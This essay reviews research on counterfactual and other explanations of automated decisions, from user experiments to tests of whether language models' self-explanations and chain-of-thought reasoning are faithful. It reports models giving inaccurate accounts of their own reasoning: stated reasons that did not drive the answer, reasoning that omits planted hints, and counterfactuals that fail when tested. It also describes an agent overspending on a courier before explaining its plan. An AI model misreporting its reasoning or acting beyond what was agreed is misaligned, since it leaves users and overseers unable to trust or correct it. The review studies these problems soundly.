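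The ideal of a true causal model explains how a statement about an unrealised case can be correct. Such a model of the bank and its customers in March determines what would have happened if the neighbour had applied, whether or not anybody finds out. It determines what will happen to our applicant next year only if it also includes whatever will lead the bank to keep or change its threshold. Karimi adds that when circumstances change, usually only one causal mechanism changes. This helps anyone who has the whole model. When the threshold rises to 6.5, the bank can keep its equation for debt, replace one number and tell the applicant that she now needs 46,000 euros. She cannot work this out herself from the old advice alone.

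Karimi also notes that a neural network has a structural causal model, in which the layers and outputs are the endogenous variables. The network's owner can inspect every part and run it on any input, so the difficulty of learning causes from data hardly arises. The bank is therefore much better placed to make claims about its software than about its customers, although the network's billions of small steps are too many for a person to follow.

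This suggests a way to divide the work between the bank and our applicant. Without knowing how a pay rise would affect her debt, the bank can tell her that its current formula approves anyone whose debt is at least 60,000 euros less than twice their income. She probably knows better than the bank where the extra money would go, and can work out how large a pay rise to ask for.

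## Experiments with people

The applicant may learn nothing from a bank's correct description of its rule. She has to understand the description, work out what it means for her own finances and decide whether to ask for that pay rise. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people do this, usually with simulated systems not much more complicated than the loan formula. In some tests, participants predict what the system will do with a new case or make a decision of their own. In others, they rate their satisfaction or their trust in the system, or choose the explanation they prefer. These two kinds of test can give different results, because an applicant may be satisfied with an explanation that taught her nothing.

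Methods for producing counterfactual explanations greatly outnumber tests of whether the explanations help people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 21% of the papers included any testing with users, and about 7% tested specific properties of the method they proposed.

### The same explanation in two tenses

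*Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* reports two experiments, with 243 participants in total, that compare explanations about the past (counterfactuals) with explanations about the future (prefactuals). Each participant read only one type. The first experiment used a simulated app that supports decisions about grass growth on dairy farms. The second used a similar task set on an alien planet, where knowing about farming presumably didn't help.

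The researchers then tested two kinds of judgement. In a prediction, people reason from causes to an outcome. For example, they might be told that a customer earns 40,000 euros and owes 30,000, and asked whether the bank will lend to her. In a diagnosis, they reason from an outcome to a cause. They might be told that the bank refused a customer who earns 40,000 euros, and asked whether her debt was high.

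Participants were more accurate at diagnosis than at prediction, and the counterfactuals and prefactuals helped them equally with both tasks. Dai's thesis, *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), appears to include the same two experiments and also reports that participants were equally satisfied with the two kinds of explanation.

People learned no more about the app from the counterfactual than from the prefactual. We might have expected them to learn more from the counterfactual if it explained something and the prefactual were merely a forecast. The result also fits the causal calculation for our applicant, where the same three steps gave the income she needed last March and the income she needs next March. It doesn't refute the view that only past events can be explained, since someone who holds that view can reply that forecasts also teach people how a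 system works.

A finding of no difference is also weaker evidence than a finding of a difference. With 243 people divided between two experiments, a small advantage for one tense could easily go unnoticed. Participants judged only what the app would predict or diagnose, so the experiments tested whether people understand a prefactual as well as a counterfactual, but not whether a prefactual about a real farm or bank would come true.

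The difference between diagnosis and prediction matters for an applicant who is planning ahead, because she needs to predict what the bank will do with next year's figures. She may find that harder than seeing why the bank refused someone, and putting the explanation in the future tense would not change that.

### Predicting what a system will do

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which give a reason using the word "because". They recruited 127 people online to try SafeLimit, an app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a standard approximate formula for blood alcohol with five inputs: units of alcohol, drinking time, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach was full.

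In the training phase, participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each answer. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units of alcohol instead of four. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank four units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. In the test phase, all the groups judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The table gives each group's accuracy over both phases and its average total on two rating scales.

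| What participants read | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than four correct answers out of 80. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of either group. The counterfactual group rated satisfaction and trust clearly higher than the causal group did, while the control group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other two.

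The test phase resembles our applicant's situation in October. Participants had read explanations of decisions the app had already made, and they had to predict decisions they had not seen. The benefit of the explanations did not differ reliably between the two phases. An explanation of one person's result can therefore help somebody predict the next person's, which is what Douglas wanted explanations to do.

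Between training and test, participants in all groups improved on the cases about gender and stomach fullness, but not on those about units, weight or drinking time. Gender and stomach fullness each had only two possible values, whereas drinking time had 60 and weight had 36. Warren and colleagues suspect that inputs with more possible values were harder to learn about. They suggest that people may better understand advice to improve a credit score from "bad" to "good" than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6.

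That is discouraging for our applicant, whose income and debt can each take thousands of values. The bank could tell her she needs a "high" income, which would be easier to remember, but she would not know whether 44,000 euros was enough. An exact figure for her own case would help her most, because she would not have to learn the whole rule from examples.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports a larger set of four experiments, with 731 participants in total, that supports the main result. Some participants used an app about drinking and driving, and others used one about the safety of chemicals, which most people have few opinions about. In the first experiment, 177 people rated the helpfulness of explanations for 16 decisions and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases. Counterfactual and causal explanations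 had the same content and differed only in wording. For example, the causal explanation was that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, and the counterfactual was that he would have been over it if he had drunk on an empty one. Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than the causal explanations, but those who read them predicted the app's decisions no more accurately.

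Warren and colleagues also review earlier experiments, with mixed results. In one, explanations that answered "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" questions all improved prediction and diagnosis over no explanation, but the "what if" explanations were not appreciably better than the rest. So describing something that has not happened seems to help people predict a system about as much as other kinds of explanation do.

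Working out a case that has not happened is harder than reading about one. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, some participants judged whether a system's recommendation would change if one input changed. They were slower and less accurate than participants who predicted a recommendation directly from the inputs, and they found the task more difficult. A bank that publishes its formula gives our applicant everything she needs in principle. If it also tells her that 45,000 euros would be enough with the same debt, she does not have to do the reasoning that people find hard.

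### Deciding for oneself

A driver who has been drinking usually wants to know whether she may drive, not whether she can predict an app's decisions. In the second experiment of *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions*, participants made this kind of decision themselves. They read explanations of the app's decisions, then said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle a chemical in a series of new cases. Counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did, although the two had helped equally when the task was to predict the app's decisions.

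One possible reason is how people picture what they read. Warren and colleagues describe eye-tracking research in which people who heard a causal statement looked at a single image, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several. Psychologists take this as a sign that a counterfactual makes people think of both the facts and the alternative. Someone who reads that Elliot would have been over the limit on an empty stomach therefore has a warning in mind when she makes her own decision. But this doesn't explain why thinking of both didn't improve people's predictions about the app.

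Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, note that in an earlier experiment, participants' decisions most closely matched the app's after explanations that described a worse outcome. They treat this result with caution because the experiment was not designed to test it and because rating the explanations first may have influenced the later decisions. Their own experiment therefore varied whether explanations described an outcome better than the real one, which psychologists call an "upward" counterfactual, or a worse one, called a "downward" counterfactual.

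The experiment was an online game in which participants fed a pack of 20 aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they could choose up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model then calculated from their choice how much the pack grew or shrank, by up to ten aliens a round. The hidden rule was that the second plant made the pack grow only when combined with one or two leaves of the fourth. More leaves of the second plant were better up to five, but this pattern did not hold for a sixth, so participants could not succeed simply by choosing as many leaves as possible.

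After every second round, one group saw a diet that would have given a better result (an upward counterfactual), and another saw one that would have given a worse result (a downward counterfactual). A third group saw one of each, and a control group saw only its past choices. The researchers recruited 161 people and analysed the games of 158. The upward group performed best, and the group that saw both kinds also appeared to do better than the downward and control groups. In a survey after the game, the upward group knew more than the downward group about which plants mattered.

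The result for the game itself is easy to explain, because an upward counterfactual contains a better diet that a participant can copy in the next round without understanding anything. The survey is more interesting evidence because it suggests that participants also learned something about the rule. Kuhl and colleagues think that an explanation works best when its direction fits the task. This could reconcile their result with the earlier one, since growing a pack means looking for something better, while deciding whether it is safe to drive means avoiding something worse.

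The game also satisfied the assumption that causes so much trouble for advice about loans, because the model never changed and no other player competed for the same food. A diet that would have been better in round four was still a good choice in round five, so a counterfactual about the past could also serve as a prefactual. If the researchers had changed the rule halfway through, participants who trusted the feedback from earlier rounds might have done worse than those who had received none.

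Counterfactuals can also change decisions without necessarily improving them. Five of the experiments in Dai's thesis used risky-choice scenarios, in which people tend to choose differently depending on whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses. An AI system proposed the option that people do not typically choose. Participants were reluctant to follow the proposal, and more reluctant than when it came from a human expert, but they switched to it when they received a counterfactual explanation. In the classic scenarios, the safe and risky options have the same expected result, so someone who switches has not made a better choice. A bank could presumably use counterfactuals in the same way to steer applicants towards a particular loan.

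People might also hope to get better at doing a task without the system's help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that ordinary explanations often fail at this because they justify the system's choice without considering what the person was thinking. The paper instead proposes predicting which choice the person is likely to make, then explaining how the system's choice differs. It finds that such explanations can improve people's decision-making skills. They are an unusual case of explaining an event that has not happened. In Miller's terms, the fact is the system's choice and the foil is the predicted choice, which the person has not made and may never make.

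### What people prefer to hear

Even users who could benefit from a counterfactual may not want one. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) studied explanations for targeted advertisements and loan applications using conjoint analysis, a market research technique in which participants choose between alternatives that differ in several features and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. Counterfactuals were not popular except after a negative outcome, such as a refused loan.

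Kuhl and colleagues report that after a positive outcome, participants preferred a ranking of the inputs by importance to a counterfactual about how things could have gone worse. After a negative outcome, they chose counterfactuals about as often as rankings, so "not popular unless" does not mean that people then preferred counterfactuals. A refused applicant has an obvious use for knowing how she could have been approved, but a successful one may not see why she is being told how she could have been refused.

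Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of “Even if...” Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, offer successful applicants semifactual explanations, which describe a change that would leave the decision as it is. Suppose our applicant's colleague earns 50,000 euros and owes 30,000, which gives him a score of 7 and a loan. The bank can tell him that it will still approve him even if he takes on another 10,000 euros of debt, since his score will then be exactly 6. If the bank gave him a counterfactual instead, it would tell him that it will refuse him if he takes on another 15,000 euros of debt. In Kenny and Huang's user study, people found semifactuals more useful than counterfactuals after a bank had accepted their loan application.

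Neither the extra debt nor the second approval has happened, so the semifactual describes only unrealised events. On its own, it also fails Woodward's test for an explanation, because his third condition requires a change that would alter the result. The colleague learns that his approval does not depend on his owing exactly 30,000 euros, but not what it does depend on. People can evidently find a statement useful even if it is not an explanation under one of the leading philosophical theories.

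Kenny and Huang measured how useful people found the explanations, not whether the explanations helped anyone get a better loan. A semifactual can also discourage people. If a bank tells a refused applicant that it would refuse her even with twice her savings, her situation may seem hopeless, and she still hasn't been shown what would help. When a bank accepts an applicant, it has little reason to volunteer a semifactual. In one of Kenny and Huang's examples, an applicant could halve her down payment and still get the loan, but the bank would rather have the larger payment because it reduces the risk.

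Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built a program that generates counterfactual explanations for smart homes and offices, where fixed rules control devices such as lamps. If a lamp comes on unexpectedly, the program works out the smallest change that would have kept it off. They asked 17 people to compare these explanations with causal ones. Participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and because the language was simpler, but preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. Their answers may indicate what matters to users, but the sample is too small to show how common each preference is.

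People prefer explanations they can act on, even for what has already happened. In the first six experiments of her thesis, Dai asked people to choose between causal explanations. They preferred to explain symptoms by a treatable disease rather than by one with no known treatment. Treatability has no obvious bearing on which disease the patient has, so participants seem to have let their hopes for the future influence their judgment about the present. Their preference for simplicity was stronger still, and they chose a simple explanation that offered no control rather than a complex one that did. Counterfactuals weakened this preference for simplicity.

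This complicates Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's proposal to separate explanation from recommendation. The two may have different standards, but people who ask for an explanation do not separate them. If the bank gives our applicant two true accounts of why it refused her, one about her age and one about her income, she may well think the second is the better explanation simply because she can do something about her income.

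### Feeling informed

An explanation that people like can give them more confidence than they should have. One of the experiments that Warren and colleagues review used an app that recommended insulin doses to people with diabetes. Participants who read contrastive rules reported a better understanding of the system than participants without explanations. But they were no better at predicting the correct dose, and they tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues call this an ethical concern, because a company could choose the explanation that customers like and leave them trusting a system they do not understand.

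Their own counterfactual group is less worrying, because its trust was not significantly higher than that of people who had read a bare description, and it was slightly more accurate. In *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, a 2024 talk, Byrne concludes that preferences and accuracy do not fully align. Tests of explanations should therefore measure both. A bank whose survey found customers satisfied would still not know whether they could predict its next decision.

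Self-reports are unreliable even when people answer honestly. Byrne (2023), in *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes how people believe they understand a device or system very well until they have to explain how it works. They then notice the gaps in their knowledge and judge it more accurately. A bank could use this by asking our applicant to explain in her own words what would happen if her debt rose by 10,000 euros, so that she discovers any gaps in her understanding before she applies.

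People may also misunderstand what an explanation is about. The paper that uses the example of Tom's refused loan reports two experiments on this, with 364 people in total. Counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions made participants more likely to believe that the factors involved were causes in the real world, a belief the explanations did not justify. The effect was weaker when the researchers pointed out that AI systems pick up correlations and not necessarily causes.

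Beckers's example of safety deposit boxes shows why this is dangerous for advice about the future. If a bank's program approves everyone who has a box, the bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have received the loan if she had had one. She might wrongly conclude that boxes make people richer, when the statement was only about the software. Misreading a statement about a past decision in this way does limited harm, but she may act on a statement about the next decision. Before-the-event explanations therefore need a clear warning about what they describe, and the second experiment suggests that even a brief warning helps.

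### When the explanation arrives

An explanation in the future tense can still come after the decision, as when the bank writes to our applicant in March about its refusal and tells her what she will need next year. None of the experiments above changed when the explanation was given while keeping its content the same. We can therefore learn from them how people understand explanations about the future, but much less about whether to explain a decision before or after making it.

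In the training phase of Warren and colleagues' study, participants gave an answer before they saw each explanation. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions*, participants saw the case, the decision and the explanation together, without guessing first. In both studies, participants predicted the app's decisions with similar accuracy whether they had seen counterfactual or causal explanations. Guessing first does not seem to give either kind of explanation an advantage, though the studies also differed in other ways.

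When people use a system repeatedly, the same message can come after one event and before the next. In the alien game, players received feedback on round four before they chose in round five, so it explained the last outcome and prepared them for the next. A person who uses an app every week is in the same position, whereas our applicant has to wait a year between decisions.

In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) infer that explanations harm understanding if people receive them before they can reflect on a model and its predictions. They base this on Karl Weick's theory of how people make sense of surprising events, which he developed for organisations. According to Weick, people understand events in retrospect and find out what they think by reviewing what they have said and done. For a hospital, Kaur and colleagues suggest that every member of the care team should first review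 a proposed diagnosis alone and then discuss it with the others.

Kaur and colleagues develop a theory and illustrate it with invented cases, so their claim about timing is a hypothesis for others to test. They are concerned about explanations that come before the person has formed an opinion, whereas most of the dispute is about explanations that come before the event. A doctor who receives a diagnosis and its explanation together has no chance to reflect first, even though the software has already produced its output. Our applicant, who hears in October how the bank will decide in March, has five months to reflect. If the hypothesis is right, it is a reason to let people think before they are given an explanation, but not a reason to delay the explanation until the decision has been made.

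Explaining early has one advantage that doesn't depend on psychology. A passenger who learns about roadworks before her car changes course can tell it to keep to its usual route. If she learns about them afterwards, she may understand the detour just as well, but she can no longer prevent it. Only an experiment can settle whether passengers would use this opportunity or simply accept more of what the car proposed. A good experiment would give every passenger the same message, half of them before the turn and half after it, and record both how much they trusted the car and whether they objected in the right cases.

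### From simulated apps to current systems

Most of these experiments used simple, fixed rules. SafeLimit had five inputs, and the aliens' growth depended mainly on two plants. The researchers could calculate every decision, so they could make sure that the explanations were true. Participants were mostly paid volunteers from English-speaking countries, who had little to lose by misunderstanding SafeLimit or the aliens' diet.

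Some results should still apply to more complicated systems, because they concern how people read explanations, not how the software works. There is no obvious reason why a person refused by a neural network would care less about the missing approval than a person refused by a formula. Nor is there an obvious reason why people would be less likely to prefer explanations that do not make them more accurate, or to mistake a fact about the software for a fact about the world. The finding that counterfactuals and prefactuals performed equally well may also apply to how well people understand explanations of these systems, but it is unreliable where the system is likely to change before the next decision.

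The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over. Participants who read the most helpful explanations still got more than a third of the SafeLimit cases wrong, even though they had only five inputs to consider. A single counterfactual describes an even smaller part of a model with hundreds of inputs. *ACTER* (2024) tested explanations of a system that makes a series of decisions, a simulated driving agent that had learned by trial and error. Participants saw crashes the agent had caused, along with counterfactuals about what it could have done earlier to avoid them. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the agent's failures. A crash may result from several actions in succession, and someone who knows how one crash could have been avoided may not know what the agent will do on another stretch of road.

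*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) suggests that findings may be mixed because researchers have chosen the wrong uses for counterfactuals. Most designs assume that a person wants an explanation of a single prediction. The paper instead uses counterfactuals to explain groups of cases together, an idea that came from dairy farmers who were trying out models that predict disease in their animals. This seems promising for people who want to know what a system will do next, because what several cases have in common is closer to a general rule than any one of them. White and d'Avila Garcez had complained that a single counterfactual leaves out the general rule.

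Explanations from current systems may also be false, and people cannot always tell. In the last two experiments of *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions*, the app gave wrong decisions and wrong explanations. Participants rated the explanations about alcohol as less helpful than those about chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice that something was wrong. When the explanations were correct, participants had rated those about alcohol higher. People thus have some defence against false explanations, but much less when the subject is unfamiliar.

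Our applicant knows her own finances but not the bank's network. She would probably notice if the bank said it had rejected her application because of a debt she had already repaid. If it promised her that 45,000 euros would be enough next year, she couldn't tell from experience whether the network behaves that way. In the laboratory, the researchers had checked such statements for the participants, but outside it somebody has to test the system itself.

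## Tests of language models and agents

If the bank replaced its network with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, it could ask the model for reasons instead of using a separate tool such as LIME. The model could write out its reasons before deciding on our applicant, or predict how it would decide if she earned 45,000 euros. If the bank used it as an agent, which carries out tasks using other software, it could also write a plan before acting. But a language model can also write plausible reasons that played no part in its decision, so researchers have tried to measure how reliable such reasons are.

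### Scoring an explanation by unseen answers

The true cause of a language model's answer is usually unknown, so researchers cannot simply compare the model's explanation with it. They test what the explanation allows an observer to predict. The observer, who may be a person or another language model, sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answers to similar questions, with and without the explanation. Simulatability, in this sense, is how well the explanation lets the observer predict those answers.

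For example, the bank's language model refuses our applicant and explains that her debt is more than half her income. An observer has to predict its decisions on ten other customers, six of whom it will refuse. Without the explanation, the observer guesses that the model will refuse all ten, as it refused her, and gets six right. With the explanation, the observer predicts a refusal only for customers whose debts exceed half their income, and gets eight right. The observer is wrong about two customers with small debts, whom the model refuses because they have just changed jobs, a reason the explanation did not include.

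The gain in accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Here the result is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the observer's mistakes. A score of 1 means it removed all of them, and a negative score means the explanation misled the observer. If the observer had got five right with the explanation, the score would be −0.1 / 0.4 = −0.25.

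The test predates today's language models. Hase and Bansal (2020) asked which kinds of algorithmic explanation help users predict a model's behaviour. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, follow their design, in which observers make predictions first without explanations and then with them. Chen and co-authors (2023) applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers and called it counterfactual simulatability, because the new questions are altered versions of the original. They measured observers' accuracy with explanations but not without them. In the bank example, this would give a score of 8 out of 10 without showing that the observer would have got 6 anyway.

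The test measures an explanation of a past answer against answers the observer has not yet seen, which fits Douglas's view of explanation. However, an explanation can pass without being faithful. If the model refuses people because of their postcode, and people in those postcodes also have large debts, an explanation that mentions only debt will still help the observer predict refusals. Hong and Roth warn that an explanation can improve predictions without describing the model's internal process.

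### What a model's own explanations are worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, the models judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. Others concerned people's incomes, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. The two cases in a pair came from real data and differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age, except in the dilemmas, which the researchers handled separately. Five language models acted as observers.

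The explanations made all 18 models easier to predict. Depending on the model, they raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and removed 11% to 36.5% of the observers' mistakes, a measure called normalised gain. The benefit depended heavily on the subject, with an average normalised gain of 42.8% for diabetes but 6% for the moral dilemmas.

Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question is not fully predictable. For one model, Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

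Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

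Explanations helped people less than they helped language models. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. For example, one participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and drew the wrong conclusion about how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers. The sample is small and GPT-4 is older than the models Mayne and colleagues tested, but a similar gap between confidence and accuracy appeared in the experiments with insulin advice.

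We should therefore be careful about replacing human observers with language models. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model that acted as a judge matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, although there were only two possible answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem, which arose when language models predicted the output of text classifiers, such as programs that infer a person's profession from a biography. The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was right in half of them. An observer that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct profession would therefore score 50%. Yet on several datasets, observers that had seen neither explanations nor examples of the classifier's output scored above 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes.

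Explanations added little to this. Replacing the profession names with labels such as "Class 1" did not solve the problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then just revealed which profession each label stood for. These results show that a high score can depend more on the observer than on the explanation. They do not refute Mayne and colleagues, who subtract what observers can predict without explanations.

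The test also works better for some tasks than for others. In an example from Chen and co-authors, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight it will assign to the bill, but an explanation of the first answer can't be expected to include that. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer texts. Explanations helped observers predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suspect that the test suits tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge.

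### Naming the change that would alter the answer

Our applicant would probably rather ask the model what she needs to change than predict its decisions on ten strangers. Wachter and colleagues' method finds such a change by running the model on many altered inputs. A language model can instead write its own counterfactual in a single reply, without anyone running it on the altered figures. That counterfactual is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, which the bank can check by entering the new figures.

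The early study *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested several families of models and found that they sometimes struggled to produce a counterfactual at all. When they did produce one, their answer to the altered input often differed from the answer that the counterfactual was supposed to lead to. In the bank example, the model would tell the applicant that 45,000 euros would be enough, then refuse her when somebody entered that figure.

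*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) identifies a trade-off between making a counterfactual valid, so that it changes the answer, and making it minimal, so that it changes the input no more than necessary. By default, models gave counterfactuals that were valid but trivial. A model could safely tell our applicant that she would have received the loan with an income of 400,000 euros, but that would not show her where the limit lies. If it gave a more informative figure, such as 41,000 euros, it might well be wrong. The study attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that the models, when reasoning, did not spontaneously try to predict their own answer to the altered input. Explicitly instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

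*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models proposed changes that were more likely to alter their own decisions and that more often targeted the evidence people considered important. But it also found that prompts could make counterfactuals look better without making them more accurate. Guiding the models with rationales made the proposed changes smaller and closer to human judgement, but less likely to change the model's decision. An applicant who received one of these explanations would have no way of noticing that the change might not work, since a small, sensible change is what she would hope to hear.

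The bank's advantage is that it can expose a false counterfactual with one trial run. It could have the language model propose changes, test each one, and report only those that work. These counterfactuals would be as reliable as those from Wachter and colleagues' search, at least for the current model, but their reliability would come from the trial runs rather than from the model's account of itself.

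### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider does?

If a language model had access to information about itself that nobody else has, its statements about what it would do could be valuable even where nobody can test them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such an advantage in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that occurred without their prompting. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of computer code and, in 26 of 30 responses, misstated the range of numbers it could return. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

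They collected thousands of such cases and turned them into claims that a particular edit to the request would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. This treats what a language model "would have answered" as a frequency, which researchers can measure at any time by running the model repeatedly, whereas our applicant can't repeat last March.

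Without training, models assessed these claims about themselves poorly. In one test, a user asked whether somebody had behaved badly and added an opinion. The model was then asked whether its answer would have been different without that opinion. The small model Qwen3-8B always answered yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no. After training on tens of thousands of claims, the small model identified 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer and wrongly reported a change in 9% of the others. The large model still identified only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer.

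Karvonen and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. If a model had private information about itself, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither model did so. In earlier work, Binder and colleagues found no such advantage in 2024 in a similar test with planted hints, while Li and colleagues found one in 2026 with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after more training when the behaviour is this varied.

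Mayne and colleagues find an advantage in explaining but not in predicting. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for observers who read each kind of explanation.

| Model family | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
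| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take them as evidence of self-knowledge. But another model's reasons for the same answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so these explanations seem to be useful mostly because they give a sensible account of why anyone would choose that answer. Some of the remaining benefit may come from the model's written reasoning, which it could consult when it explained itself. However, Gemma 3, the only family without such reasoning, also showed a small advantage.

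Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions, but none improved the observers' predictions either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that caused it, but almost never the connection between them. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, and it chose a channel called "xqc" because that name was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

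### Reasons that come before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. By Leue and colleagues' definition, this is an ante hoc explanation because it comes before the answer. Hong and Roth compare it with what they call post-hoc explanations, in which a model justifies an answer it has already given. The same model writes both, so "post-hoc" here refers to the order, while in most of XAI it refers to a separate technique.

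A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Reasons can therefore influence the answer only if the model writes them first. But the answer also depends directly on everything in the request, so the written reasons may leave out something that influenced it. For example, our applicant's file might contain a note from the branch manager saying that she seems unreliable. The model could write three sentences about her income and debt, then refuse her because of the note without mentioning it.

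Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They might add to an exam question that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, then see whether the model switches to B and whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' written reasoning can leave out such influences. Mayne and colleagues consider the method outdated for the strongest models, which follow such hints less and less. However, Karvonen and colleagues report examples of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted hints. Anthropic acknowledged in the documentation for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

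In Hong and Roth's study, reasons written before the answer helped observers about as much as reasons written afterwards. They improved a weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points when written before and 31.5 when written after. For a stronger judge, the improvements were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied the order of answer and explanation, and they reached the same overall conclusion when they gave observers the written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users. So the order seems to matter little for prediction, just as tense mattered little for people who learned from counterfactuals and prefactuals. Order could still matter for faithfulness, which these comparisons do not measure. One could test this directly by altering the written reasons and checking whether the answer changes.

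### Explaining a plan before carrying it out

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) hold that explanations are necessarily post hoc when a system gives a single answer to a single input. An agent takes several actions over time, so it can also explain itself while planning, after planning but before acting, between actions, or at the end. "Necessarily" is too strong, since the bank can explain in October how its formula will treat an application in March. But agents still differ, because an agent with a plan has already made a choice that can be explained before the action takes place.

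In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to get a document to an office by nine the next morning, says it is urgent, and sets no price limit. The agent sends it by a courier that charges 150 dollars and promises delivery by ten. Afterwards, the agent could explain that it chose this service because the request was urgent and had no price limit. The user would understand the bill but would probably still have to pay it. If the agent had explained its plan first, the user could have set a limit and noticed that the promised delivery time was after the deadline.

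Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, gives a further reason for explaining before acting. Suppose a program crops a black girl out of a class photograph and later explains that the picture was for the yearbook of a boys' school. Somebody judging this explanation may feel pressure to accept it, perhaps unconsciously, because rejecting it would mean admitting that a biased decision has already taken effect. Michael would rather have the program propose the crop, give its reason and wait for approval. He accepts that this is not always possible, for example when a car has to swerve to avoid a cyclist and there is no time to consult the passengers.

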